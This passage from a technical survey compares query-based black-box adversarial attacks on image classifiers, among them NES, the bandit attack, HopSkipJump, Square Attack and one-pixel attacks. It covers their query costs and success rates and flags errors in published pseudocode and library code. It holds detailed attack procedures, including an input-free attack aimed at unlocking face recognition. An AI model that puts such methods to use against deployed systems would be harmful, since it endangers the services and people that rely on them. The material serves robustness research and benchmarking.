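The theory also suggests when larger batches stop being worth the extra queries. If η doubles each time n quadruples, scaling up from n = 50 and η = 0.01 gives η = 0.05 at n = 1,250. A single step then moves every value from its starting point to the edge of the permitted range, so a longer step has little use, and extra samples can only improve the signs of the gradient estimate. No published sweep tests this prediction.

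The ICML results are hard to explain with the random-walk model in the previous section. A median of 11,550 queries is about 230 steps at n = 50, but the model predicts almost no further gain after 50 steps. Part of the explanation may be that η didn't stay at 0.01. Ilyas and colleagues refer readers to their source code for details such as "learning rate adjustment", although they do so when describing a different version of the attack, for services that return only the top scores.

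*Source code for mindarmour.attacks.black.natural_evolutionary_strategy* (2019), a public implementation from Huawei's machine-learning library MindSpore, uses a momentum of 0.9 and halves the step size when the loss is higher than it was at the start of the last 20 steps. In the model, momentum and smaller steps late in an attack both help, but nobody seems to have published a comparison with and without them.

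Anyone running that comparison with this code should check its settings first. The documentation gives defaults of 96 samples per step, a maximum step size of 0.01 and a cap of 500,000 queries, while the code uses 128, 0.05 and 10,000. If the step size is reduced while processing one picture, the smaller value also carries over to the next.

The setting for n, the number of samples per step, has a more serious fault. The code draws noise once per step, and a separate batch-size setting determines how many noise samples it draws. If a user doubles n and leaves the batch size alone, the code submits the same noisy copies twice. This doubles the query count without improving the estimate, so a sweep of n would make larger values look useless.

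### Query caps, other networks and rounding

The high success rates for targeted attacks depend on allowing many queries. The median in the ICML experiment was 11,550 queries, so an attacker limited to 10,000 would have succeeded on fewer than half the pictures. That experiment and the December 2017 one both used the same settings for every ImageNet picture, so nobody knows whether the eight failures needed more queries or just a different step size.

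Results on one network may not carry over to another. *NATTACK* (2019) reports that the performance of NES varies between networks, probably because the gradient estimate becomes unstable when the loss isn't smooth. The ImageNet results above come from Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and VGG16, convolutional networks designed in 2014 and 2015. The results don't cover vision transformers, a newer design that splits a picture into patches and processes them as a sequence.

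Researchers who run the network themselves can also submit pictures with unrounded pixel values. An attacker who has to upload 8-bit files can't, because each value must be a multiple of 1/255, or about 0.004. If the attacker adds noise to an 8-bit picture and saves the result, rounding removes the change to about 95% of the values at σ = 0.001, but only about 15% at σ = 0.01.

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* reports this problem with software that reads text in images, where each query passes through 8-bit rounding and JPEG compression. The paper concludes that the noise's standard deviation, σ, must be large enough for the noise to survive both. The best σ for an attacker who uploads files may therefore be well above the 0.001 that most later work adopted.

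## From a bounded change to a minimal one

The NES attack stops at the first image within the perturbation bound that gets the target label. It doesn't look for the smallest change, and it usually uses the whole bound. With a step size of η = 0.01 and a bound of 0.05, a value reaches the edge of the bound if it moves in the same direction in all of the first five rounds. Even if every estimated sign were random, this would happen to one value in 16, or about 17,000 of the 268,203. *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2018) reports an average ℓ∞ change of 0.050 when NES was run with this bound towards each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

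A minimal attack keeps the wanted label as a requirement and makes the distance from the original as small as it can.

### Shrinking a successful change

The method that takes the fewest queries is to search along the line from the adversarial example x′ back to the original picture x₀. The attacker queries x₀ + α(x′ − x₀) for different values of α. The classifier gives the picture the target label at α = 1 but not at α = 0, so repeatedly halving the interval finds a point where the label changes. Each halving takes one query, so ten queries locate the point to within a thousandth of the distance between the two pictures.

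Under an ℓ∞ bound, clipping works better than scaling because it reduces only the changes that exceed the bound. Suppose three values have changed by 0.05, 0.02 and −0.01, and the bound is 0.025. Scaling by half leaves 0.025, 0.01 and −0.005, while clipping leaves 0.025, 0.02 and −0.01.

Neither version is likely to improve much on a fresh NES result. The attack stops as soon as the label changes, so the image is often just past the decision boundary, and a small move back toward the original loses the new label. To get much closer to the original, the attacker has to find a better direction, which takes new gradient estimates.

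One way to do that is to bisect over ε, running the whole attack again with a smaller bound after each success and a larger one after each failure. Another is to add a distance penalty to the loss, as Carlini and Wagner do. Their ℓ2 attack minimises

‖x′ − x₀‖² + c · max( highest other score − target's score, 0 ).

The scores here are logits, the network's outputs before it converts them to probabilities. Differences between logits equal differences between log-probabilities, so an attacker who sees the probability of every class can compute the formula exactly. If c is too small, the picture stays near the original and keeps its label, and if c is too large, the distance has little effect on the result. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a public library of attacks, describes a binary search for the smallest c that works, with a new minimisation for each value.

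NES can supply the gradient of the second term, and the gradient of the distance is 2(x′ − x₀), which needs no queries. However, the length of the NES estimate now matters, because the attacker must weigh it against the penalty. The ℓ∞ norm is also an awkward penalty because it penalises only the largest change, as *Feature Squeezing* (2017) explains.

ZOO uses a penalty of this kind. Du and colleagues ran ZOO with and without the penalty, starting from a plain grey picture. The penalty raised the mean number of queries by 43%, from 77,513 to 111,218, and reduced the average ℓ2 size of the change by 18%, from 2.04 to 1.67.

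### A worked bisection

Suppose an attacker allows up to 100,000 queries per run and gets the following results. The query counts are invented.

| ε tried | Result | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | success | 12,000 |
| 0.025 | success | 30,000 |
| 0.0125 | failure | 100,000 |
| 0.01875 | success | 55,000 |
| 0.015625 | failure | 100,000 |

The search takes 297,000 queries, about 25 times as many as the first success took, and failed runs account for two thirds of them. It ends with a change of at most 0.01875. In an 8-bit file, that bound allows a change of four whole colour levels and the last failed bound allowed three, so an attacker who uploads such files has no bound in between left to try. Starting each run from the last successful image, clipped to the new bound, might reduce the number of queries.

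A smaller ε requires more queries because it limits how much the attacker can gain from each correct sign. To first order, F can rise by at most ε times the sum of the sizes of the slopes, so halving ε halves the largest possible rise. The attacker then needs twice the margin of right signs over wrong ones to reach the same F. In the constant-gradient model, an attacker who makes one estimate and takes one step needs four times the queries to double that margin. If ε is below the true minimum, the attack can't succeed with any number of queries.

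### Why the result is only an upper bound

A success at ε = 0.01875 proves that the smallest possible change is no larger than that, but a failure at 0.0125 doesn't prove that it is larger than 0.0125, since the attack may have run out of queries or followed poor estimates. In the earlier untargeted experiments, NES failed on about half the pictures at ε = 0.01, though almost all of the pictures it failed on had an adversarial example within the bound. The bisection also treats every failure as final, so one unlucky run can keep it from trying the smaller bounds again.

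Attacks designed to minimise distance can still find changes of different sizes. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) compared several on the same networks. On VGG-19, an ImageNet network, the median ℓ2 change from Carlini and Wagner's attack was about 70% larger than that from DeepFool, a white-box attack that moves towards the nearest class boundary. But on MNIST, DeepFool's median was about 40% larger than Carlini and Wagner's. Brendel and colleagues also ran their own attack ten times on one image, and the runs reached two different solutions at similar distances.

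Proving that no smaller change exists requires analysing the network itself. Ilie, Popescu and Stefanescu (2021), in *EvoBA*, note that the algorithms for such proofs handle only limited classes of models, scale poorly to larger networks and need complete knowledge of the network's internals. An attacker who can only send queries has none of that knowledge.

### When the target's score is missing

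When the target class is missing from a top-k list, Ilyas and colleagues start from the other end, with a picture that already belongs to that class, and gradually turn it into the original. Their attack works as follows:

1. Choose a picture of the target class and clip every value to within ε = 0.5 of the original's.
2. Use NES to estimate the gradient of the target's score.
3. Take a step that raises the score, and clip the result to within ε of the original. If the target has dropped out of the returned list, try again with a shorter step.
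4. If even the shortest permitted step loses the target, return to the previous bound and make future reductions half as large.
5. Otherwise, keep the new picture and reduce ε by 0.001.
6. Repeat from step 2 until ε is 0.05 and the target is the top class.

Suppose a pixel value is 0.30 in a photograph of skiers and 0.95 in the dog photograph that the attacker starts from. Clipping first lowers the 0.95 to 0.80. When ε reaches 0.2, the value can be at most 0.50, and at the end it can be at most 0.35. The picture comes to look like the skiers while the classifier still returns "dog". NES has to keep raising the "dog" score because each reduction of the bound removes some of what made the picture look like a dog.

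The published pseudocode omits the line that shortens the step in step 3, and without it the loop could run forever. The pseudocode also halves the reductions in ε but never makes them larger again. After five halvings, ε would fall by only 0.00003 per round, so lowering it by another 0.1 would take 3,200 rounds, or about 160,000 queries.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the hardest case, k = 1, against Inception-v3 on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The attacker saw only the top class and its probability, so the target class had to stay ranked first throughout. The attack succeeded on 93.6% of the pictures, with a median of 49,624 queries. When the attacker saw all 1,000 class scores, the median was 11,550.

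Much of the increase in queries comes from the number of rounds. Reducing the bound on the change from 0.5 to 0.05 in steps of 0.001 takes 450 rounds. With 50 queries for each gradient and one to test the new image, that is 22,950 queries even if every step succeeds. In an earlier test, with the top ten scores visible, Ilyas and colleagues reported 95.5% success and a mean of 104,342 queries. If that mean counts each failure as a million queries, the successful attacks averaged about 62,000.

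### When there are no scores at all

In the label-only setting, NES has no number to work with, so Ilyas and colleagues construct one. They define

R(x) = k − (the target's rank in the returned list).

With five labels, first place gives 4 and fifth place gives 0. When k = 1, R records only whether the classifier returned the target label. They then average R over noisy copies of the picture,

S(x) = E[ R(x + δ) ],

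where each entry of δ is uniform between −0.001 and 0.001. A picture deep inside the target's region keeps its label under this noise, while a picture near the border sometimes loses it. S therefore measures how securely the picture holds the target label, and the attack uses it in place of the probability. Everything else follows the top-k attack.

With k = 1, this version succeeded on 90% of 100 pictures, using a median of 2.7 million queries, which would cost about $6,500 per picture at Clarifai's price. With only 100 pictures, the gap between 90% and 93.6% could easily be chance, but the difference in queries could not.

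Nearly all of that difference comes from estimating S. Each value of S takes 50 queries, and each gradient uses 50 values, so one step needs 2,500 queries instead of 50. The two medians therefore correspond to similar numbers of steps, about 1,080 without scores and 970 with the top score. A single query can detect a tiny change to the image if it returns a probability with six decimals, but the same change usually leaves the label unchanged, and an average over 50 labels is uncertain by up to 0.07.

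S is also informative only very close to the border. If the border is locally flat, the combined noise from S and NES moves a picture only about 0.001 perpendicular to it, however many pixels there are. Tightening the bound by 0.001 can move the picture by as much as 0.5. Further from the border, every copy gets the same label, so the estimated gradient is zero. The attack then tightens the bound until the target label disappears, and the halving in step 4 brings the picture back towards the border, where the noise changes labels again.

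### Attacks that follow the border

Other label-only attacks stay at the border deliberately and minimise distance from there. Brendel and colleagues published the Boundary Attack in December 2017. It also starts from a picture with the wanted label, but estimates no gradient. In each round it does the following:

1. Add a small random change that keeps the distance from the original the same, and query the result.
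2. If the wanted label survives, move slightly towards the original and query again.
3. Keep the new picture if it still has the wanted label. Otherwise, discard it.

The attack adjusts the size of the random changes so that about half of them keep the label, as one would expect near a flat border. It has converged when it can no longer move towards the original.

Discarding failed attempts wastes queries. Across 20 pictures, the attack on ResNet-50 needed an average of about 1.2 million queries per picture to converge. A change that people would barely notice takes far fewer. In one targeted example, a picture that started as a Dalmatian clearly looked like a cat after about 10,000 queries.

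*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) also uses the failed attempts. Each round begins with a binary search towards the original image, which brings the current image to the border of the region with the wanted label. The attack then tries random noise in many directions, adds up the directions that kept the label and subtracts those that lost it. The sum points roughly straight across the border, into the region with the wanted label. The attack steps in that direction, halving the step until the image has the wanted label, and the next round begins. For an ℓ∞ attack, it uses the signs of the sum for the step and clipping for the search back towards the original.

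The sum is very similar to the NES estimate, with +1 or −1 in place of F. At the border, those labels are almost as useful as scores. If the border is flat and the picture lies exactly on it, B labels give a direction whose cosine with the true one is about 0.80 × √(B/d), provided B is much smaller than d. Mirrored NES with exact scores gets 0.71 × √(B/d) from the same number of queries, because it uses two for each direction. The label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues gets only 25 directions from its 2,500 queries per step. Using those queries on 2,500 separate directions at the border would give a cosine about eight times as large.

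Chen, Jordan and Wainwright compared their attack with the Boundary Attack on ResNet-50, using 100 ImageNet pictures. The table gives the median ℓ∞ change after a given number of queries.

| Attack | 1,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary, untargeted | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.030 |
| HopSkipJump, untargeted | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| Boundary, targeted | 0.615 | 0.596 | 0.326 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 0.329 | 0.219 | 0.091 |

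The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Boundary Attack, which minimises ℓ2 distance. But HopSkipJump also had the smaller median change in all four corresponding ℓ2 comparisons at 20,000 queries that used ImageNet or CIFAR-100 with ResNet.

Targeted attacks still require many queries. After 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump's median change was nearly twice the 0.05 limit in the NES experiments and about nine times the 0.01 that a white-box attack achieved. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright suggest that starting from an arbitrary picture of the target class can trap the attack in a poor local minimum. They also point out that all such attacks need queries near the border, so a service could hinder them by limiting those queries or by returning "unknown" for uncertain pictures.

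### Changes to a few pixels

The norm determines whether Gaussian noise is a sensible way to probe the classifier. Under ℓ∞ or ℓ2, a good attack changes nearly every pixel slightly, as NES does. Under ℓ0, the attacker wants to change only a few pixels, by any amount, so noise added to every pixel is less suitable.

With 25 mirrored pairs, the largest entries of the NES estimate would mostly be noise, so an attacker would gain little by keeping only those. Even a perfect gradient would be a poor guide to which pixels to change, because it describes the effect of very small changes, and a few-pixel attack may need to turn a dark pixel white.

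According to *Feature Squeezing*, Carlini and Wagner's white-box ℓ0 attack gets round this by running their ℓ2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixels that matter least, until the ℓ2 attack fails.

Attackers who can see only the classifier's scores search directly over pixel positions and colours. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) uses differential evolution, which improves a population of candidate solutions without gradients. Each candidate consists of five numbers: a pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. The search starts with 400 random candidates and creates 400 more in each round. In the standard rule, a new candidate is a + 0.5 × (b − c), where a, b and c are existing candidates chosen at random. It replaces its predecessor only if the classifier's scores are better for the attacker. With a limit of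 100 rounds, one search takes at most about 40,400 queries.

Changing one pixel was enough to make three networks mislabel, on average, 68.36% of pictures in Kaggle's version of CIFAR-10, which includes blurred and otherwise altered pictures. In a more restricted test on the original CIFAR-10, the rates were between 22.6% and 35.2%. The attack fooled AlexNet, an older network, on 16.04% of ImageNet pictures. For the Kaggle pictures, Su and colleagues tried all nine wrong classes in turn and counted a success if any worked, so a single untargeted result could take more than 360,000 queries.

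Changing more pixels allows each colour change to be subtler. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) changes five pixels of CIFAR-10 images by an average of 19.39 levels per colour channel, and includes the size of the change in its objective. Ilie and colleagues use a simpler search, which gives random colours to a few random pixels in each of several copies of the image, keeps the best copy and repeats. The search needs only the classifier's top class and its probability.

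A network's resistance to one kind of change is a poor guide to its resistance to the other. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) notes that networks vulnerable to the usual attacks may resist one-pixel attacks, and vice versa.

### Dropping the demand for a small change

Sometimes an attacker doesn't care what the picture looks like. Du and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to unlock a face recognition system but has no picture of an authorised face. Their "input-free" attack starts from a uniform grey picture, with every value at 0.5, and uses NES to raise the score of the target class. The only limit on the change is that values must stay between 0 and 1.

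The attack also adds the same noise pattern to every part of the image. It estimates a gradient for one square of 64 × 64 pixels and repeats that square, which reduces the number of values to estimate from 268,203 to 12,288. On Inception-v3, it reached all 1,000 ImageNet classes with a mean of 1,701 queries.

Removing the perturbation bound contributed very little to this. Starting from the same grey picture, ordinary NES needed a mean of 3,948 queries with the 0.05 bound and 3,770 without it. Both are far below the mean of 24,780 for photographs in the first NES experiment, probably because a grey picture contains little evidence for any class, so the attack has less to overcome. The rest of the saving comes from repeating the pattern, and some of it from momentum. All 1,000 attacks started from one picture, so the means describe how hard the targets were to reach from grey, and other starting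 pictures could give different results.

The same experiments compare attacks with and without momentum, a comparison that is lacking for ordinary attacks on photographs. With the repeated pattern, a momentum of 0.4 cut the mean number of queries from 1,959 to 1,701. In a smaller test with 20 target classes, the number of queries fell as momentum rose to 0.7, then increased beyond that. Du and colleagues attribute the increase to signed steps continuing in the same direction for too long at a momentum of 0.9.

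## Comparisons with other query-based attacks

Without prior knowledge of the gradient, an attacker can hardly improve on NES for a given number of measured slopes. Most rival attacks therefore use information from the image, from earlier steps or from another network. Others do not estimate the gradient and instead test candidate changes directly.

### The bandit attack

*Prior Convictions*, by Ilyas and colleagues, describes an attack that uses two regularities in the gradient. Gradients at successive steps are similar, so the estimate from one step is a good first guess for the next. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph also tend to have similar gradients, so the attack can use one number for a whole square tile of pixels.

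The attack takes its name from bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses an action and learns only the loss from that action. Here the action is a guess at the gradient, and the loss is low when the guess points the same way as the true gradient. The attacker can measure this loss with queries, because a finite difference along the guess gives the inner product of the guess and the gradient.

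The attack stores its current guess as a vector v. With F as the loss on the true class and p, q and a as fixed constants, each step works as follows:

1. Draw a random noise vector u.
2. Query x + p(v + qu) and x + p(v − qu).
3. Update the guess: v ← v + a · [ F(x + p(v + qu)) − F(x + p(v − qu)) ] / (pq) · u.
4. Move the picture by η along v for an ℓ2 attack, or along the signs of v for an ℓ∞ attack, and clip it to the bound.

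Both queries contain the same v, so to first order it cancels out of the difference. This leaves 2(g·u)u, which is twice the NES estimate from one mirrored pair. The guess v is therefore roughly a running sum of single-pair NES estimates. Without tiles, the bandit attack is close to NES with n = 2 and momentum in which past estimates don't decay.

For ℓ∞ attacks, step 3 uses a slightly different update that keeps every entry of v between −1 and 1. The vector v then equals the hyperbolic tangent of the running sum, which has the same signs as the sum.

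The published pseudocode has a sign error. It adds the gradient of a loss that the attacker wants to minimise, so following it literally would make the true class more likely. Chen and colleagues, who adapted the attack for their 2026 work with an image generator, give the update with the correct sign.

With tiles, v and u have one number per tile and colour, and the attack enlarges them to full size before each query. Ilyas and colleagues used tiles of 6 × 6 pixels, which reduces the 268,203 values for Inception-v3 to about 7,500. The cosine similarity of an estimate falls as 1/√d, so having 36 times fewer values makes it six times larger. The estimate misses any part of the gradient that varies within tiles, but tiling still improves it if the gradient averaged over tiles has a cosine similarity above 1/6 with the true gradient. In a test on 5,000 ImageNet pictures, Ilyas and colleagues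 found that this similarity stayed relatively high even for large tiles.

### What the two priors achieved

Ilyas and colleagues tested the bandit attack and NES in the same untargeted ImageNet experiment, with a cap of 10,000 queries. They don't state the perturbation bounds with the results, but elsewhere in the paper they use 0.05 for ℓ∞ and call 4.0 typical for ℓ2. The table gives failure rates on Inception-v3, followed by the mean number of queries for successful attacks.

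| Attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2%; 1,735 | 34.4%; 2,938 |
| Bandit, no tiles | 11.6%; 1,781 | 30.4%; 2,690 |
| Bandit, with tiles | 4.6%; 1,117 | 15.5%; 1,858 |

Reusing earlier gradients halved the failures under ℓ∞ but made little difference under ℓ2, where most of the improvement came from tiles. The bandit attack's mean query counts understate the gain because they include harder pictures on which NES failed. On the pictures where NES succeeded, the version with tiles averaged 703 queries under ℓ∞ and 999 under ℓ2.

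The paper's text overstates the gains. It says the attack fails six times less often under ℓ∞ and three times less often under ℓ2, but the table gives ratios of 4.8 and 2.2. It also says the attack uses five times fewer queries under ℓ2, but the table shows a factor of 2.9.

The bandit attack's advantage under ℓ2 did not carry over to other networks. With the same settings, Ilyas and colleagues found that NES failed on 10.1% of pictures on ResNet-50 and the bandit attack on 9.7%. On VGG16, NES failed on 11.6% and the bandit attack on 17.2%. Under ℓ∞, the bandit attack still failed less often than NES on both networks, with 3.4% against 10.4% on ResNet-50 and 8.4% against 10.5% on VGG16.

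On VGG16 under ℓ2, the bandit attack's successes took a mean of 594 queries, less than half as many as NES needed. It solved easy pictures quickly but failed on some that NES could solve. These make up at least 5.6% of all the pictures, because the bandit attack's failure rate was 5.6 percentage points higher than that of NES.

Ilyas and colleagues did not test NES with tiles, so their results don't show how much of the reduction in queries came from the bandit update and how much came from the smaller search space. The update isn't necessary to reduce queries, since ordinary NES needed about half as many when Du and colleagues repeated one noise pattern across a grey picture (see the previous section).

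### Learning a distribution of adversarial pictures

The NES attack moves one picture and uses the noisy copies only to measure slopes. NAttack, the method in *NATTACK*, returns to the original idea of a search distribution and looks for one whose random draws are likely to be adversarial. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2020), in *AdvFlow*, describe how it produces each picture:

x′ = clip( ½(tanh z + 1) ), where z is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

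The hyperbolic tangent turns any number into a valid pixel value between 0 and 1, and clipping then keeps the perturbation within the bound. NAttack chooses σ by grid search and updates μ with the NES gradient estimate. Every query is an image within the bound, so any query could be an adversarial example.

Dolatabadi and colleagues recommend rescaling the losses in each batch to have mean 0 and variance 1, a step they take from NAttack. Subtracting the mean removes most of the large constant in the losses, which the ordinary attack cancels by using mirrored pairs.

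AdvFlow replaces the hyperbolic tangent with a normalizing flow, an invertible neural network that turns Gaussian noise into realistic pictures. The attacker trains the flow on ordinary photographs, finds the values of z that correspond to the original picture, and searches for a small shift in them. NAttack adds independent noise to each value, whereas AdvFlow's changes follow the shapes in the picture. This makes them harder to detect, because many detectors rely on adversarial pictures having different statistics from ordinary ones.

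Dolatabadi and colleagues report that their attack succeeds more often and uses fewer queries than NAttack against defended networks. The attacker needs photographs to train the flow, but using a similar dataset instead of the classifier's own training data gave almost the same performance.

### A substitute network as a guide

Liu and colleagues found that a substitute network's gradient, which can be computed without querying the target, is almost orthogonal to the target's gradient. NES estimates are also almost orthogonal to the target's gradient, so an estimate can help an attack even when it is only weakly aligned with the true gradient.

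Suppose the substitute's gradient has a cosine of 0.05 with the target's, which is an angle of about 87 degrees. A 25-pair NES estimate for Inception-v3 has a cosine of only 0.0097, and NES would need about 1,340 queries to reach 0.05. If the attacker knows the part of the gradient along the substitute's direction and measures k random directions at right angles to it, the best combined estimate has a cosine of

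√( c² + (1 − c²) · k/d ),

where c is the substitute's own cosine. With c = 0.05 and 25 pairs, this gives 0.051, so nearly all the value of a single estimate comes from the substitute.

Queries matter more over many steps because the errors in NES estimates are random and tend to cancel, while a substitute can be wrong in the same way at every step. Prior-guided random gradient-free estimation (PRGF), the method in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, combines queries with a substitute. It draws random directions biased towards the substitute's gradient, then measures slopes on the target, as NES does.

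Attacks assisted by a substitute model now lead the most comprehensive benchmark, *BlackboxBench*. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) implemented 29 query-based attacks in one codebase and tested them on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. MCG, which exploits similarities between networks and between images, was the best score-based attack overall, and PRGF came close. Zheng and colleagues conclude that attacks assisted by a substitute need fewer queries and smaller image changes.

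An attacker can use these methods only with a substitute trained on a similar task. Many trained networks are freely available for ImageNet, but an attacker targeting a private classifier with unusual categories may have to build a substitute, and the queries used to train it would count towards the total number of queries.

### CMA-ES and other evolution strategies

Tiles make it more practical to adapt the shape of the noise, which NES attacks on full-sized pictures don't do. With 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, a full covariance matrix has about 4.7 million separate entries, compared with 36 billion for a full-sized picture.

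Qiu, Custode and Iacca (2021), in *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies*, compared NES with CMA-ES, which adapts the covariance of its sampling distribution, and with (1+1)-ES, which adds noise to a single candidate and keeps the result if it scores better. All three methods optimized a perturbation of 3,072 numbers, which the attack then enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels. The attacks were untargeted, with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05 and a cap of 10,000 queries. The table gives success rates and the mean number of queries for successful attacks.

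| Network | (1+1)-ES | NES | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 80.2%; 38 | 94.9%; 332 | 100%; 156 |
| Inception-v3 | 69.5%; 114 | 86.9%; 528 | 98.9%; 346 |
| ResNet-50 | 70.7%; 89 | 89.8%; 533 | 99.9%; 281 |

Many of these pictures needed hardly any searching, with a median of between 3 and 71 queries for every method and network. Each search started from Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, clipped to ±0.05, which sets about 96% of the values to −0.05 or 0.05. *Yet Another but More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack* (Meunier, Atif and Teytaud, 2019) had already shown that a single random pattern of suitably sized tiles can fool ImageNet networks.

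The gap was much larger on harder tasks. At ε = 0.01 on ResNet-50, CMA-ES succeeded on 83.5% of pictures, NES on 35.7% and (1+1)-ES on 22.1%. In targeted attacks on the same network, also with 10,000 queries, CMA-ES succeeded on 77.1%, NES on 4.2% and (1+1)-ES on 6.2%.

These figures probably reflect the NES settings more than NES itself. Qiu and colleagues used a population of one, with 10,000 rounds for 10,000 queries, so they had no queries left for mirrored pairs. In an untargeted attack F is never negative, so without mirroring or some other correction, each update moves towards the latest noise vector even if that noise lowered the loss. By contrast, the 2018 targeted NES attacks on Inception-v3 took a median of 11,550 queries without tiles. Qiu and colleagues suggest that CMA-ES may have done better because it uses a population.

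Adapting the covariance matrix may have contributed little to the attack's success, because 10,000 queries can't determine the matrix's 4.7 million entries. The attack more likely succeeded because it could adjust the noise scale and compare 25 candidates at a time.

Meunier and colleagues provide stronger evidence for evolution strategies because they compared theirs with the bandit attack and the parsimonious attack, which considers only images in which every pixel value changes by the full ε. On Inception-v3, with a cap of 10,000 queries, their best untargeted attack succeeded on 99.2% of images with a mean of 630 queries, about 90 fewer than the best earlier method. They don't state ε alongside their headline figures. For targeted attacks with a cap of 100,000 queries, they report 100% success and a mean of 6,662 queries. In the replication described earlier, NES needed a mean of 16,284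 queries with the same cap, but comparisons between papers are only rough.

Meunier and colleagues note that (1+1)-ES and CMA-ES belong to the family of natural evolution strategies. For large searches they favour a version of CMA-ES that adapts one width per value, because its computing time grows in proportion to the number of values. They expect this version to suit targeted attacks, which need precision, and (1+1)-ES to suit untargeted attacks, where fast random exploration is often enough.

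### Searching without a gradient estimate

SimBA, SignHunter and Square Attack try a change, query the result and keep the change if it helps.

SimBA picks a direction from a fixed set of perpendicular directions and tries a small step along it. If that doesn't help, it tries the same step in the opposite direction. When the loss is nearly linear, one of the two steps must help unless the slope along that direction is zero. Attackers often use smooth, wave-like patterns as directions, because low-frequency noise is more likely to fool a network than noise that changes from pixel to pixel.

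SignHunter, by Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, searches for the signs of the gradient. It changes every value by +ε or −ε, then flips the signs of these changes in large blocks, then in smaller and smaller ones, and keeps each flip that raises F. Suppose four neighbouring pixels have slopes of 3, 1, −2 and −4. Raising all of them changes F by −2ε. Flipping every sign changes F by +2ε, so the attack keeps the flip. Flipping the first two back gives +10ε, the best possible result, after only three queries. The method is fast here because neighbouring slopes mostly have the same sign, a regularity that tiles also exploit. If the signs alternated, the attack would have to flip pixels one by one.

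Square Attack picks a randomly placed square in the image and sets each colour channel there to +ε or −ε from the original. It keeps the change if the score improves, and the squares shrink as the attack continues. Like SignHunter, it tests changes of the full permitted size, so the scores differ much more than those of the slightly noisy copies in NES. This should make both attacks less sensitive to rounding.

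In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) ran SimBA, Square Attack and the bandit attack on 100 ImageNet pictures under an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, or about 0.031. Square Attack succeeded on every picture for AlexNet, ResNet-18, VGG-16 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, and on 81% for ResNet-50. SimBA's success rates ranged from 43% to 85%, and the bandit attack's from 25% to 49%. SimBA and Square Attack were limited to 10,000 iterations, and the bandit attack to 5,000. SimBA averaged about 1.4 to 1.5 queries per iteration, so it was allowed the most queries of the three.

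Tariolle and Yger did not include NES in their comparison. In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, Square Attack was the best random-search method and SignHunter was the best gradient-estimation method. NES is also a gradient-estimation method.

### Where NES stands in 2026

Researchers still treat NES as the starting point for query-based attacks. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) calls it foundational and presents many later methods as improvements on it. However, researchers often choose newer attacks when they want a strong one to test a defence. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), which proposes a defence against score-based attacks, singles out Square Attack as very powerful and query-efficient.

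The best recent result for NES comes from searching the internal representation of an image generator instead of pixels. Chen and colleagues encoded each picture with the generator Stable Diffusion, partly turned it into noise, and let the generator remove the noise in five steps. They made small changes to the representation before and after each step. The representation has 48 times fewer numbers than the picture, so a random direction tends to align much more closely with the gradient than it would in pixels.

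They tested six score-based attacks in this way on 1,000 ImageNet images and eleven networks, including vision transformers. They limited each round of changes to an ℓ∞ bound of 0.1 in the internal representation and set no bound on the pixels. The table gives the networks' average accuracy after each attack, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack. Without an attack, the average was 89.4%.

| Attack | At most 360 queries | At most 720 queries |
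|---|---|---|
| ZO-signSGD | 21.3% | 12.1% |
| SignHunter | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| NES | 24.2% | 12.6% |
| Bandit | 26.6% | 16.7% |
| Square Attack | 37.7% | 24.1% |
| SimBA | 79.6% | 70.8% |

NES did better than the bandit attack, Square Attack and SimBA at both budgets. The winner, ZO-signSGD, is nearly the same method but uses one-sided differences. This let it measure 30 directions per estimate, compared with 15 for NES, using about the same number of queries, which should in theory give it an advantage. The standard deviation of ZO-signSGD's average accuracy across three runs was at most 0.3 points, so its lead of 2.9 points at 360 queries is probably real, but its lead of 0.5 points at 720 may not be.

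These results don't show how the attacks would rank in ordinary pixel space. SimBA changes one number at a time, so with 60 queries per round it can alter at most 60 numbers, while NES alters all of them. Square Attack's patches may also suit pixels better than an image generator's internal representation. The ranking also changed when Chen and colleagues used extra queries to adjust the text prompt that guides the generator. SignHunter then reduced accuracy to 13.2%, ZO-signSGD to 15.4% and NES to 16.3%, with about 665 queries each.

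For attacks on pixels, NES is now mainly a baseline. Attackers can use the gradient of a substitute model if they have one, or SignHunter or Square Attack if they don't. NES remains competitive for estimating gradients in a smaller search space, and it is easy to add to an attack because it needs only the classifier's outputs.

### How much tuning changes the ranking

An attack's success rate can depend as much on its settings as on its method. On ResNet-50, the bandit attack succeeded on 96.6% of pictures in Ilyas and colleagues' ℓ∞ experiment and on 25% in Tariolle and Yger's. Tariolle and Yger used a tighter bound and half the query budget, but these changes probably don't explain the whole difference. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, reducing ε from 0.05 to 0.03 lowered the success rate of NES on the same network only from 89.8% to 71.0%. The smaller budget should also have prevented few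 successes, because the bandit attack's successes in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment averaged only 722 queries. The attack's settings or implementation therefore likely explain much of the gap.

Some comparisons reduce this problem by using common code and standard settings, as Zheng and colleagues' benchmark does. Chen and colleagues took their implementations and settings from that benchmark. But standard settings can still favour one method when researchers move the attacks to a new search space. In Chen and colleagues' search space, SimBA's step already equalled the bound, so a larger step couldn't have helped, but different settings might have helped Square Attack.

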